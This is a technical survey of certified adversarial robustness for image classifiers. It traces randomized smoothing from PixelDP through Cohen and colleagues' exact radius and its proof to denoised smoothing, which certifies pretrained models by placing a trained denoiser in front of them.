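# Randomized and denoised smoothing: certifying large pretrained models without redesigning them

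## Before 2018: what a robustness certificate is and why network design limited it

Randomized smoothing is a technique for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter the answer of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes. The user adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and takes the most common answer. The user then calculates from the size of the majority how large a change to the input would have to be before the most common answer could differ. The calculation uses only the classifier's answers, not its internal design, so it works on networks far too large for older methods of proof. Denoised smoothing, a variant, uses a second model to remove the noise from each copy before the classifier receives it, which extends the technique to classifiers that other people trained without considering noise.

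### Adversarial examples and the defences that failed

The need for such proofs goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image altered imperceptibly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies it. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including ones with a different number of layers or different training images. An attacker can therefore prepare an image on one network and use it against another.

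Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave largely linearly. If a network's output is roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, tiny changes to many thousands of pixel values, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output. From this explanation they derived a fast way to produce adversarial examples, which they added to the training data so that the network would learn to classify them correctly. This method, adversarial training, remains one of the few defences of its period to have held up.

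Most attacks follow a gradient. The attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the error, and repeats, pulling the image back whenever it strays too far from the original. A defence that makes the gradient unusable stops this procedure, so it can look robust without being robust.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. Some put a step in front of the classifier that blocked useful gradients, such as a filter meant to clean the image. The researchers ran the filter normally in the forward direction but calculated the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged, which was accurate enough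 to guide the attack. Other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's creators had set. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the defences when used alone. The adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, which does not hide its gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

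Random noise and image cleaning, the two ingredients of denoised smoothing, were thus both among the defences that failed. Researchers kept relying on noise after these failures were exposed. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that defences which inject noise into a network often still appeared robust because their gradients were obscured. They added that the warning signs Athalye and colleagues had listed could not settle whether a given defence had this problem.

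Even a strong attack can make a network look more robust than it is. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) calculated the exact worst-case error of several small networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and compared it with the error found by a strong gradient attack. On one network, with changes of up to 0.4 to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack raised the error rate to 39.22%, but the true worst case was 48.98%. The attack therefore missed a damaging change for nearly one image in ten. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, and a list of failed attacks cannot show that.

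### Threat models, norms and certificates

A proof of robustness needs a precise statement of which input changes the attacker may make. This set of allowed changes is called the threat model, and most papers define it by a limit on the size of the change, measured by a norm. The symbol δ denotes the list of changes to all the pixel values, which are scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

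The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. An attacker with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 may shift every value in the image at once by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. This limit, about 0.031, is the usual one for CIFAR-10.

The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of all the δᵢ². In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that an attacker limited to an L2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

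A change with the same L-infinity norm can have a larger L2 norm on a larger image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and shifting every one by 8 steps gives an L2 norm of about 12, but an L-infinity norm of only 8/255. So a guarantee against L2 changes of 1.0 on this image covers only a small part of what an L-infinity attacker with the usual limit may do. Neither norm accurately measures what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by a pixel can produce a large L2 change that nobody would see, and Tjeng and colleagues left the definition of a "perceptually similar" change as an open problem.

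A certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction stays the same for every allowed change to a given input. The certified radius is the size of change up to which the proof holds. A two-class linear classifier is easy to certify. It predicts the class from the sign of a score, w·x + b, and the certified radius is the L2 distance from x to the boundary between the classes, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. If the score is 1 and the weight vector has length 2, the certified radius is 0.5, so no change with L2 length below 0.5 can flip the prediction.

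A certificate can cover a wrong prediction, so researchers report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a stated radius. If a model classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, and 55 of those 80 have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 55%. Certified accuracy never rises as the stated radius grows.

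Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true accuracy against the worst allowed attack, and accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound. Tjeng and colleagues report all three numbers for one MNIST network with an L-infinity limit of 0.1. A gradient attack left 95.89% of test images correctly classified, an earlier proof method certified 94.18%, and the exact accuracy was 95.62%. The gap between the bounds is narrow for a small network trained with proofs in mind, but on other networks it can be so wide that the lower bound is useless.

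### Bounding the activations, layer by layer

Before 2018, provable guarantees came mainly from deterministic verification, which analyses the network's own computation to produce proofs that hold with certainty. One family of these methods tracks the range of values each part of the network can take.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, using fixed weights, and applies a simple function to each sum. The most common function is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results are the layer's activations. To certify an image against an L-infinity limit, the verifier assigns each pixel the interval of values the limit allows. It then computes the interval in which each first-layer activation must lie, uses those intervals to do the same for the second layer, and so on up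 to the class scores. If the lower end of the correct class's score interval is above the upper end of every other class's, the image is certified.

Plain interval arithmetic takes little compute but quickly loses precision. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the x₂ terms cancel and the sum is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic does not track that y₁ and y₂ share their inputs, so it allows anything from −4 to 4. Each further layer can widen the bounds again, and the excess compounds with depth.

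Better methods track linear formulas in the original pixels instead of intervals, which preserves cancellations like this one. They still have to approximate the ReLU wherever its input could be either negative or positive. For an input between −1 and 3, the tightest straight line above the ReLU equals 0.75 at zero, where the true output is 0. Every unit whose input could have either sign adds slack like this. When the input's range lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is a straight line over that range and adds none.

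Methods that stop here are conservative, meaning they may decline to issue a certificate even when the prediction is robust. Exact methods go on to settle each undecided unit by treating its two cases separately. With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ combinations, and no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, proved that the problem is NP-complete. For a network with 300 hidden units, the verifier could need a few hours on a single input, according to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) still describes current methods as trading scale against completeness.

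Tjeng and colleagues formulated exact verification as a mixed integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem that combines yes-or-no variables with continuous ones. Their method first uses bounds that are quick to compute to find the units that cannot change state, then uses yes-or-no variables only for the rest. It ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

It also showed how much verification time depends on training. Two of the MNIST networks tested had the same design and the same 4,804 ReLUs. The one trained to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case error had an average of 121 undecided units per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify. The one trained with ordinary adversarial training had 546 and took 136 seconds. The conservative methods also depended on training. On small networks not optimised for them, the best L-infinity radius they could certify was less than half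 the true one.

### Bounding how fast the output can change

The other deterministic approach generalises the linear example above. A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose every class score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and the winning score exceeds the runner-up by a margin m. Changing the input by r lowers the winning score by at most L·r and raises the runner-up by at most L·r, so the prediction cannot change while r is below m / (2L). A single value of L for the whole network is therefore enough to certify every input with almost no computation.

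A useful L is hard to find. The simple method multiplies the constants of all the layers. Ten layers that can each at most double a difference give a bound of 1,024, but the network may never come near it, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Overestimating L by some factor shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. Cohen and colleagues judged such global bounds very loose for expressive networks, which are flexible enough to fit complicated data. Measuring how fast the output changes near one particular image could give a tighter bound, but calculating this exactly is intractable for general networks.

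Designers can build the network so that the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants is small and close to the network's true constant, for example by using layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. Researchers have kept raising the certified accuracy of such networks, but this approach requires a model specially designed from the start. Similarly, layer-by-layer bounds stay tight if the network is shallow or if training has kept most of its units away from zero, which also constrains the model.

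### The size limit

The loss of accuracy from that concession is clearest in the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified. It had 107,496 units, and their program ran out of time on only 0.31% of the test images. But the network had been trained for verification at the L-infinity limit of 8/255, and it misclassified 72.93% of CIFAR-10 test images before any attack. An ordinary network that Athalye and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 5% of the test images.

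Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no exact method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and that networks of this size could be verified only after training that made them less expressive. Conservative methods scaled further, but none had proved feasible on a network able to handle ImageNet, the benchmark of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. All of them also assumed a particular architecture or needed extensive reworking for each new one.

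*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool in the field's annual competition settled all 18 queries on an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but only 64.5% of those on CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 62.5% of those on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000. The team behind the winning tool had proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets and left out the cases that a basic bounding method could already prove, so these percentages understate how well the tool would do on an average image. The results also show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The 18 queries on the largest network included some in which the attacker could alter only a single pixel, and the transformers were cut-down versions that classified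 only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Memory is now one of the obstacles to verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes, and a verifier also has to store bounds.

None of this covers the models that people most want to use, which are large, trained only for accuracy, and too expensive for most users to retrain. It leaves open whether anyone can certify such a model without changing it.

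## 2018–2019: a certificate from random noise

Between February 2018 and February 2019, three research groups got past the size limit by certifying a smoothed classifier instead of analysing the network itself. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network, called the base classifier, predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. This noise shifts each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, is called the noise level.

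The groups studied nearly the same construction and differed mainly in how large a radius they could prove for it.

### A guarantee borrowed from privacy research

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, noticed that researchers in differential privacy had already worked out most of the guarantee. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a database without exposing anyone in it. An algorithm meets the standard if changing one row of the database barely changes the probability of any output, usually by adding noise. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the rows.

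Suppose x and x′ are two images no further apart than the attacker's limit, and A is a classifier with noise inside it. The privacy condition is that, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + γ

where ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities and γ is a small extra allowance. Lecuyer and colleagues proved that the same inequality holds for the average score of each class, taken over the noise. Write sA for the average score of the winning class on x and sB for that of its closest rival. The attacker can push the winner's score down to (sA − γ)/e^ε at the lowest, and can push the rival's up to e^ε·sB + γ at the highest. The prediction cannot change if the lower limit for the winner is above the upper limit for the rival, which rearranges to

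sA > e^(2ε)·sB + (1 + e^ε)·γ.

The experiments used ε = 1 and γ = 0.05. With these settings, if a rival class has an average score of 0.05, the winner's average must exceed about 0.56 for the certificate to hold. For the same settings, the standard formula for Gaussian noise requires σ to be about 2.5 times the L2 size of the attack.

Their system, PixelDP, adds the noise either to the image or just after an early layer. Later processing can't make a differentially private output less private, so the guarantee carries through the rest of the network whatever its size or design, which let the method scale. A PixelDP version of Inception-v3, a published ImageNet classifier, reached a certified accuracy of 59% against L2 changes of up to 0.09, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had certified accuracy on a dataset of that size before. But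 the radius was tiny, allowing an attacker to move one pixel value by only 23 of 255 steps, or many values by much less. A version with more noise reached a certified accuracy of 40% at a radius of 0.2. The bounds were too loose to be practical against L-infinity attacks.

### A larger radius from information theory

The privacy inequality is not specific to Gaussian noise, so it doesn't use everything known about that noise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced it with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The measure depends on a number a, called the order.

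Their argument combines three facts. The Rényi divergence between the noisy copies of x and the noisy copies of x + δ is exactly a‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Running both sets of copies through the same classifier can only reduce it. And there is a minimum divergence between two distributions over classes that have different winners, which Li and colleagues calculated from the two largest class probabilities, p₁ and p₂:

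−log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M), where M = (½(p₁^(1−a) + p₂^(1−a)))^(1/(1−a)).

Li and colleagues found that the smallest change in class probabilities that can alter the winner, measured by Rényi divergence of order a, brings the top two classes to a tie and scales the others by the same factor. If a‖δ‖²/(2σ²), the divergence caused by the change δ, is below this minimum, δ cannot alter the winner. Solving for ‖δ‖ and choosing the best order a gives the certified radius. When one class is far ahead, as is usual, they found that their radius was more than twice PixelDP's.

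On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 65.6% of test images at an L2 radius of about 0.14, with 80.5% ordinary accuracy. The strongest deterministic method they compared against, a cascade of several networks, certified 58.7% with 68.8% ordinary accuracy. On the simpler MNIST digits, the cascade still certified more, 74.6% against 69.0%, though it lost far more ordinary accuracy. They also attacked their own classifier and found a noticeable gap between its accuracy under attack and its proven accuracy. They could not tell whether the proof was loose or the attacks were too weak.

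### The exact radius

The proof was loose. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that anyone can prove from the class probabilities alone. Let pA be the top-class probability, the chance that the base classifier returns its most common answer under noise, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's prediction is then constant for every change with an L2 norm below

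R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With two classes, pB equals 1 − pA and the formula shortens to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can even be random. It also holds with a lower bound for pA and an upper bound for pB, which matters because nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network.

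The table gives the radius that each of the three formulas yields when all the remaining probability goes to one runner-up.

| pA | PixelDP | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.24σ | 0.67σ | 0.84σ |
| 0.99 | 0.55σ | 1.91σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.999 | 0.57σ | 2.58σ | 3.09σ |

The PixelDP radius barely grows between the last two rows. Its formula for Gaussian noise is valid only for ε up to 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 0.57σ, even if the base classifier always gives the same answer.

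Li and colleagues accepted that the new bound improved on theirs, but pointed out that its proof relies on the noise being equally strong in every direction. Their own approach also works with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. With Laplace noise, it gives a guarantee against changes whose size is measured by adding up the absolute change in each pixel.

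### Proof for two classes

An attacker changes the input x to x + δ. The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. The base classifier returns the class cA on some region of image space. The user knows only that this region contains at least a share pA of the cloud around x. The prediction is safe if every region that meets this condition also contains more than half of the cloud around x + δ.

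To check this, look for the worst region: one that holds a share pA of the cloud around x and as little as possible of the cloud around x + δ. Adding a point z to the region contributes to both shares, in proportion to the density of each cloud at z. The best points to add are those where the density of the attacked cloud is lowest relative to the density of the original one. The ratio of the two is

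exp((2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²)).

This formula depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The ratio rises steadily in that direction. Collecting points in order of increasing ratio, until they hold a share pA of the original cloud, therefore gives everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This means the worst base classifier consistent with pA is linear.

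Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, in their work on statistical tests, that no region holding at least a share pA of the original cloud can hold less of the attacked cloud than the flat region does. Let t be the value of the ratio on the flat region's boundary. Compared with the flat region, any other such region gains some points in front of the boundary, where the ratio is above t, and loses some points behind it, where the ratio is at most t. Because it still holds at least a share pA of the original cloud, it gains at least as much of that cloud as it loses. Each unit of the original cloud gained brings more than t units of the attacked cloud, and each unit lost removes at most t, so the other region holds at least as much of the attacked cloud as the flat one.

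What remains is to find where the boundary lies. Along any single direction, Gaussian noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. A flat boundary with a share pA of the original cloud behind it must therefore lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the worst region holds a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the attacked cloud. This share is above one half exactly when the centre has not yet reached the boundary, which means when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

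With more than two classes, the worst-case base classifier has two flat boundaries perpendicular to δ. It returns cA everywhere behind the rear boundary and the runner-up everywhere beyond the front one. An attack of size ‖δ‖ lowers the probability of cA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) and raises that of the runner-up to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two probabilities are equal when ‖δ‖ = R.

The radius R can also be derived from a Lipschitz bound. Two papers that followed the work of Cohen and colleagues showed that applying Φ⁻¹ to a class's probability under noise gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. With L = 1/σ, the rule from Lipschitz-based certification, under which a prediction is safe up to the margin divided by 2L, gives R. Adding noise therefore gives any network the small, known constant that designers otherwise have to build into the layers.

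### Why pA alone cannot prove more

The worst-case classifier in the proof is a valid base classifier. It returns cA with probability exactly pA under noise around x, and its smoothed version changes its answer as soon as the attack exceeds R. Someone who knows only the class probabilities cannot rule out this classifier, so they cannot certify any change larger than R. The proof works for every direction of δ, so the set of changes that the probabilities can certify is exactly an L2 ball of radius R.

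Linear classifiers attain the bound. The one in the earlier example has its boundary at distance 0.5 from the input. With noise of σ = 0.5, it returns its usual answer on 84% of noisy copies, so the formula gives 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.84), or 0.5, which equals the distance to the boundary.

For other classifiers, the smoothed prediction may hold much further out than R. Cohen and colleagues constructed an extreme case with a one-dimensional input and σ = 1. The base classifier returns one class between −0.61 and 0.61 and the other class everywhere else. At the input 0, the noisy input lands inside the interval 46% of the time, so the outside class wins with 54% and the certified radius is only 0.1. At every other input, it lands inside the interval even less often, so the outside class wins everywhere and no change to the input can alter the smoothed prediction. Certifying a larger radius here requires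 information about the base classifier beyond pA.

To see how loose the bound is for a real network, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard step-by-step gradient attack, and averaged the gradient over many draws of noise. For each correctly classified image with a certified radius R, they searched for a change that altered the prediction. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%, so for about half the images the certified radius was at least half the true one. The attack's failure on the rest is only weak evidence that their bounds are loose.

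### Certify and Predict

Cohen and colleagues turned the theorem into two algorithms. Both estimate the class probabilities by running the base classifier f on random noisy copies of the input x. One of them, CERTIFY, takes x, the noise level, two sample sizes (n₀ = 100 and n = 100,000 in most of their experiments) and a failure probability α, set to 0.001, and returns a class and a radius.

1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies of x and count the answers for each class.
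2. Take the class with the most answers as the guess for cA.
3. Run f on n fresh noisy copies and count again.
4. From the number of times the guessed class appears in the fresh count, compute a lower bound on pA that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
5. If the bound is above one half, return the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

CERTIFY first picks a class from a separate small sample, then estimates that class's share from a fresh one. The class that wins a count has probably had some luck, so using the same count for both steps would tend to overstate its share. If CERTIFY picks the wrong class from the small sample, that class will normally get less than half of the fresh count, and CERTIFY will abstain.

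The lower bound in step 4 comes from the 1934 Clopper–Pearson interval. It is the value of pA at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability exactly α. CERTIFY sets pB to one minus this bound instead of estimating it, as if every other answer went to a single runner-up. Cohen and colleagues found that this is usually close to the truth.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the guessed class gets 99,000 of 100,000 answers, an observed share of 0.99. The lower bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.989, Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. Using the observed share itself would give a radius of 1.16, so the allowance for sampling error barely reduces the radius at this sample size. With 99 of 100 answers, the lower bound would drop to 0.911 and the radius to about 0.67.

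PREDICT returns only a class, and it needs far fewer samples.

1. Run f on n noisy copies and count the answers for each class.
2. Take the two classes with the highest counts, nA and nB.
3. Calculate how likely a fair coin, tossed nA + nB times, would be to give a split at least this uneven.
4. If that probability is at most α, return the top class. Otherwise abstain.

With 100 samples, a 70–30 split passes the test at α = 0.001, but a 60–40 split does not. PREDICT returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer with probability at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most abstentions at 100 samples were on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, so the share of correct answers rose only from 65% with 100 samples to 69% with 10,000.

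With a change slightly smaller than R, an attacker can still leave the correct class with barely more than half of the answers. The smoothed classifier's true prediction is unchanged, as the certificate guarantees, but the vote is so close that PREDICT will often abstain. For users concerned about this, Cohen and colleagues suggested certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear lead.

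### The cap on a unanimous vote

If the base classifier gives the same answer on every noisy copy, its true pA might be 1, but a finite sample cannot show that. If the true probability is p, the chance of n identical answers in a row is pⁿ. The lower bound is the value of p for which this chance equals α, so p = α^(1/n). The largest radius that CERTIFY can ever return is therefore

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

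At α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, α^(1/n) is about 0.99993 and the cap is about 3.8σ. It grows very slowly with the number of samples:

| Samples, all with the same answer | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Ten times more computation thus raises the largest certifiable radius by about half a σ, and certifying one ImageNet image in 2019 already took 110 seconds. The practical way to certify a larger radius is to raise σ, but more noise destroys more of the image and so lowers the base classifier's accuracy.

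### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, at each of three noise levels and certified 500 ImageNet test images with each model. The column for radius 0 gives standard accuracy, the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly when there is no attack.

| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
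| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The zeros follow from the cap on the certified radius, which is about 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. The summary at the front of the paper mistakenly credits the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5. That noise level cannot certify a radius of 2.0 with 100,000 samples, and the full results credit the 19% to σ = 1.

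The best classifier at radius 0.5 certified 49% of images and had a standard accuracy of 67%. PixelDP had certified 40% at radius 0.2. At radius 1.0, enough to take a single pixel value from black to full brightness, the best figure was 37%. At radius 3.0 it was 12%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes, but that classifier misclassifies more than half of unaltered images. A user has to choose σ before knowing how strong an attack to expect, and the protection lowers accuracy even when there is no attack.

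Part of the gain over PixelDP comes from the mathematics alone. Cohen and colleagues applied all three formulas to the same smoothed network at σ = 0.25, and theirs certified the most images at each radius.

Noise levels are not directly comparable between small and large images. The formula for R does not depend on the number of pixels, but larger images stay recognisable under more noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so a classifier that first shrinks the image this way can use twice the noise level and certify twice the radius. The same visible change also has twice the L2 norm in an image with twice the width and height, so the doubled radius covers only changes of the same visible size.

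The pattern was the same on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, with a 110-layer network. Standard accuracy fell from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at σ = 1. The best certified accuracy was 61% at radius 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 22% at 1.0. The strongest deterministic method in the comparison could train and certify only a small network with L2 guarantees. The smoothed 110-layer network beat it at every radius. A smoothed network of the same small design also beat it, except at the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attributed this to the deterministic method's training, which pushes many weights to zero, whereas a base classifier can use its full capacity. The comparison favours smoothing in one respect, because the deterministic guarantees are certain, while each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false.

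### The base classifier still had to learn noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificate is useful only if the classifier is accurate on noisy images, and ordinary image networks are not. The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. On an image with 150,528 pixel values, noise of σ = 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 194, while the certified radius it supports is at most 1.9. At a moderately high σ, noisy photographs have practically no overlap with the clean ones used in training, so there is no reason to expect a network to classify them correctly. Lecuyer and colleagues trained without noise and got a certified accuracy of almost zero.

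Both they and Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the network with noise. Cohen and colleagues added fresh Gaussian noise to the training images, at the same σ they later used for certification. They showed that minimising the usual training error on these images raises a lower bound on an approximation of the probability of a correct answer under noise. Certified accuracy fell when the training noise did not match the certification noise, and it seemed to fall more when the training noise was too weak than too strong. A user who wants certificates at three noise levels needs three networks, and each ResNet-50 took about three days to train on four graphics cards.

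Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images but suspected that a better training objective existed. Li and colleagues had already used one, stability training, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs on noisy and clean versions of an image. It raised certified accuracy significantly.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which brought back adversarial training. SmoothAdv attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier and trains on the resulting images. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 12% to 20% at radius 3.0.

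Running an attack at every training step is slow. *MACER* (2020) removed the attack and made the certified radius part of the training objective. It measures success by the average certified radius over all test images, which equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. At σ = 0.25, it reached 0.544 on ImageNet after 118 hours of training. *MACER* reports much faster training than SmoothAdv, but its training is still slow compared with training without the extra objective. According to *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), the extra objective can in principle raise the average certified radius by 10–20%, but it increases the computation needed for training by more than a factor of ten.

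*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) made a simpler addition, a term in the training objective that encourages the network to give the same prediction under different draws of noise. The reasoning is that a network whose predictions never vary under noise already minimises the smoothed classifier's error under attack. Training stayed stable over a wide range of strengths for this term, so a developer can adjust the strength to trade accuracy against certified radius.

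All these methods improve certificates by training the base classifier for the purpose, which users of large published models want to avoid. Lecuyer and colleagues came closest to avoiding it. For their ImageNet experiment, they trained a small auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and is often used to remove noise. They built the random noise into the auto-encoder and placed it in front of the published Inception-v3. The auto-encoder was much smaller than the classifier and therefore much faster to train, and they did not have to train Inception from scratch. They did have to train Inception for another 20,000 steps on the auto-encoder's output, so the certified classifier differed slightly from the published one.

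## 2020: certifying pretrained classifiers with a trained denoiser

Smoothing an ordinary pretrained network directly gives almost no protection. In *Black-box Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured this on a ResNet-50 trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. At an L2 radius of 0.5, its certified accuracy was 4%, compared with 52% for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. Most of the loss came from the noise itself, because the same smoothed classifier labelled only 12% of unaltered images correctly.

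In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a denoiser to go in front of it. They designed the method for companies that sell image classification and may want to offer a robust version without training and maintaining a second model. They also designed it for those companies' customers, who may want robust answers but can only send images and receive labels. An earlier version of the paper called the method black-box smoothing.

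### Why the proof still holds

Write f for the pretrained classifier, D for the denoiser and η for the Gaussian noise. Denoised smoothing returns the class c with the highest probability

P(f(D(x + η)) = c).

Each noisy copy of the image goes through the denoiser and then the classifier, whose outputs are counted as votes. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires only that the base classifier return a class, so the denoiser and the pretrained classifier together can serve as the base classifier. CERTIFY then runs as before and returns the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), where pA is now the combined model's top-class probability.

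The quality of the denoiser affects the certified radius but not the validity of the proof. If the classifier cannot recognise the denoised images, the votes spread across classes, pA falls, and CERTIFY returns a small radius or abstains. Knowing every detail of the denoiser does not help an attacker inside the certified radius, because the theorem already allows for the worst base classifier consistent with pA.

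The image-cleaning defences that Athalye and colleagues broke relied on a filter to remove the attacker's changes. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, and the certificate covers small changes made by the attacker. The defender must add the noise before denoising. If the defender added it afterwards, the certificate would cover small changes to the denoised image, but a small change to the original could still change the denoised image a lot.

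### Two training objectives

The usual way to train a denoiser is to minimise its mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared distance between the clean image and the denoiser's output, averaged over training images and draws of noise:

L_MSE = E ‖D(x + η) − x‖².

Training the denoiser to minimize pixel error requires only clean images, without labels. But the certificate depends on the classifier's predictions rather than on pixel accuracy. The beak that distinguishes two species of bird may cover only a few hundred of a photograph's 150,528 values, so blurring it barely raises the error but may change the predicted label.

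Salman and colleagues therefore tried a second objective, which they called stability. It asks the classifier to give the denoised image the same label as the clean one:

L_Stab = E [ −log F(D(x + η))_f(x) ].

Here f(x) is the classifier's label for the clean image, and F(·)_f(x) is the probability it assigns to that label after denoising. If this probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. This objective does not need human labels either, because the target is the classifier's own prediction. During training, the developer calculates how changes in the denoised image would affect the loss and adjusts the denoiser accordingly, keeping the classifier's weights fixed.

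On CIFAR-10, denoisers trained from scratch for stability gave the highest certified accuracy but took far longer to train. DnCNN, a common denoising network, took 9.8 hours on one graphics card, compared with 0.8 hours when trained on mean squared error (MSE). Training from scratch for stability required too much computation on ImageNet, so Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on MSE and then fine-tuned it for stability. The fine-tuned denoisers certified more images than those trained on MSE alone, but their output looked worse. At σ = 1, for example, a denoised photograph of an elephant had strange artifacts that the MSE denoiser's version lacked.

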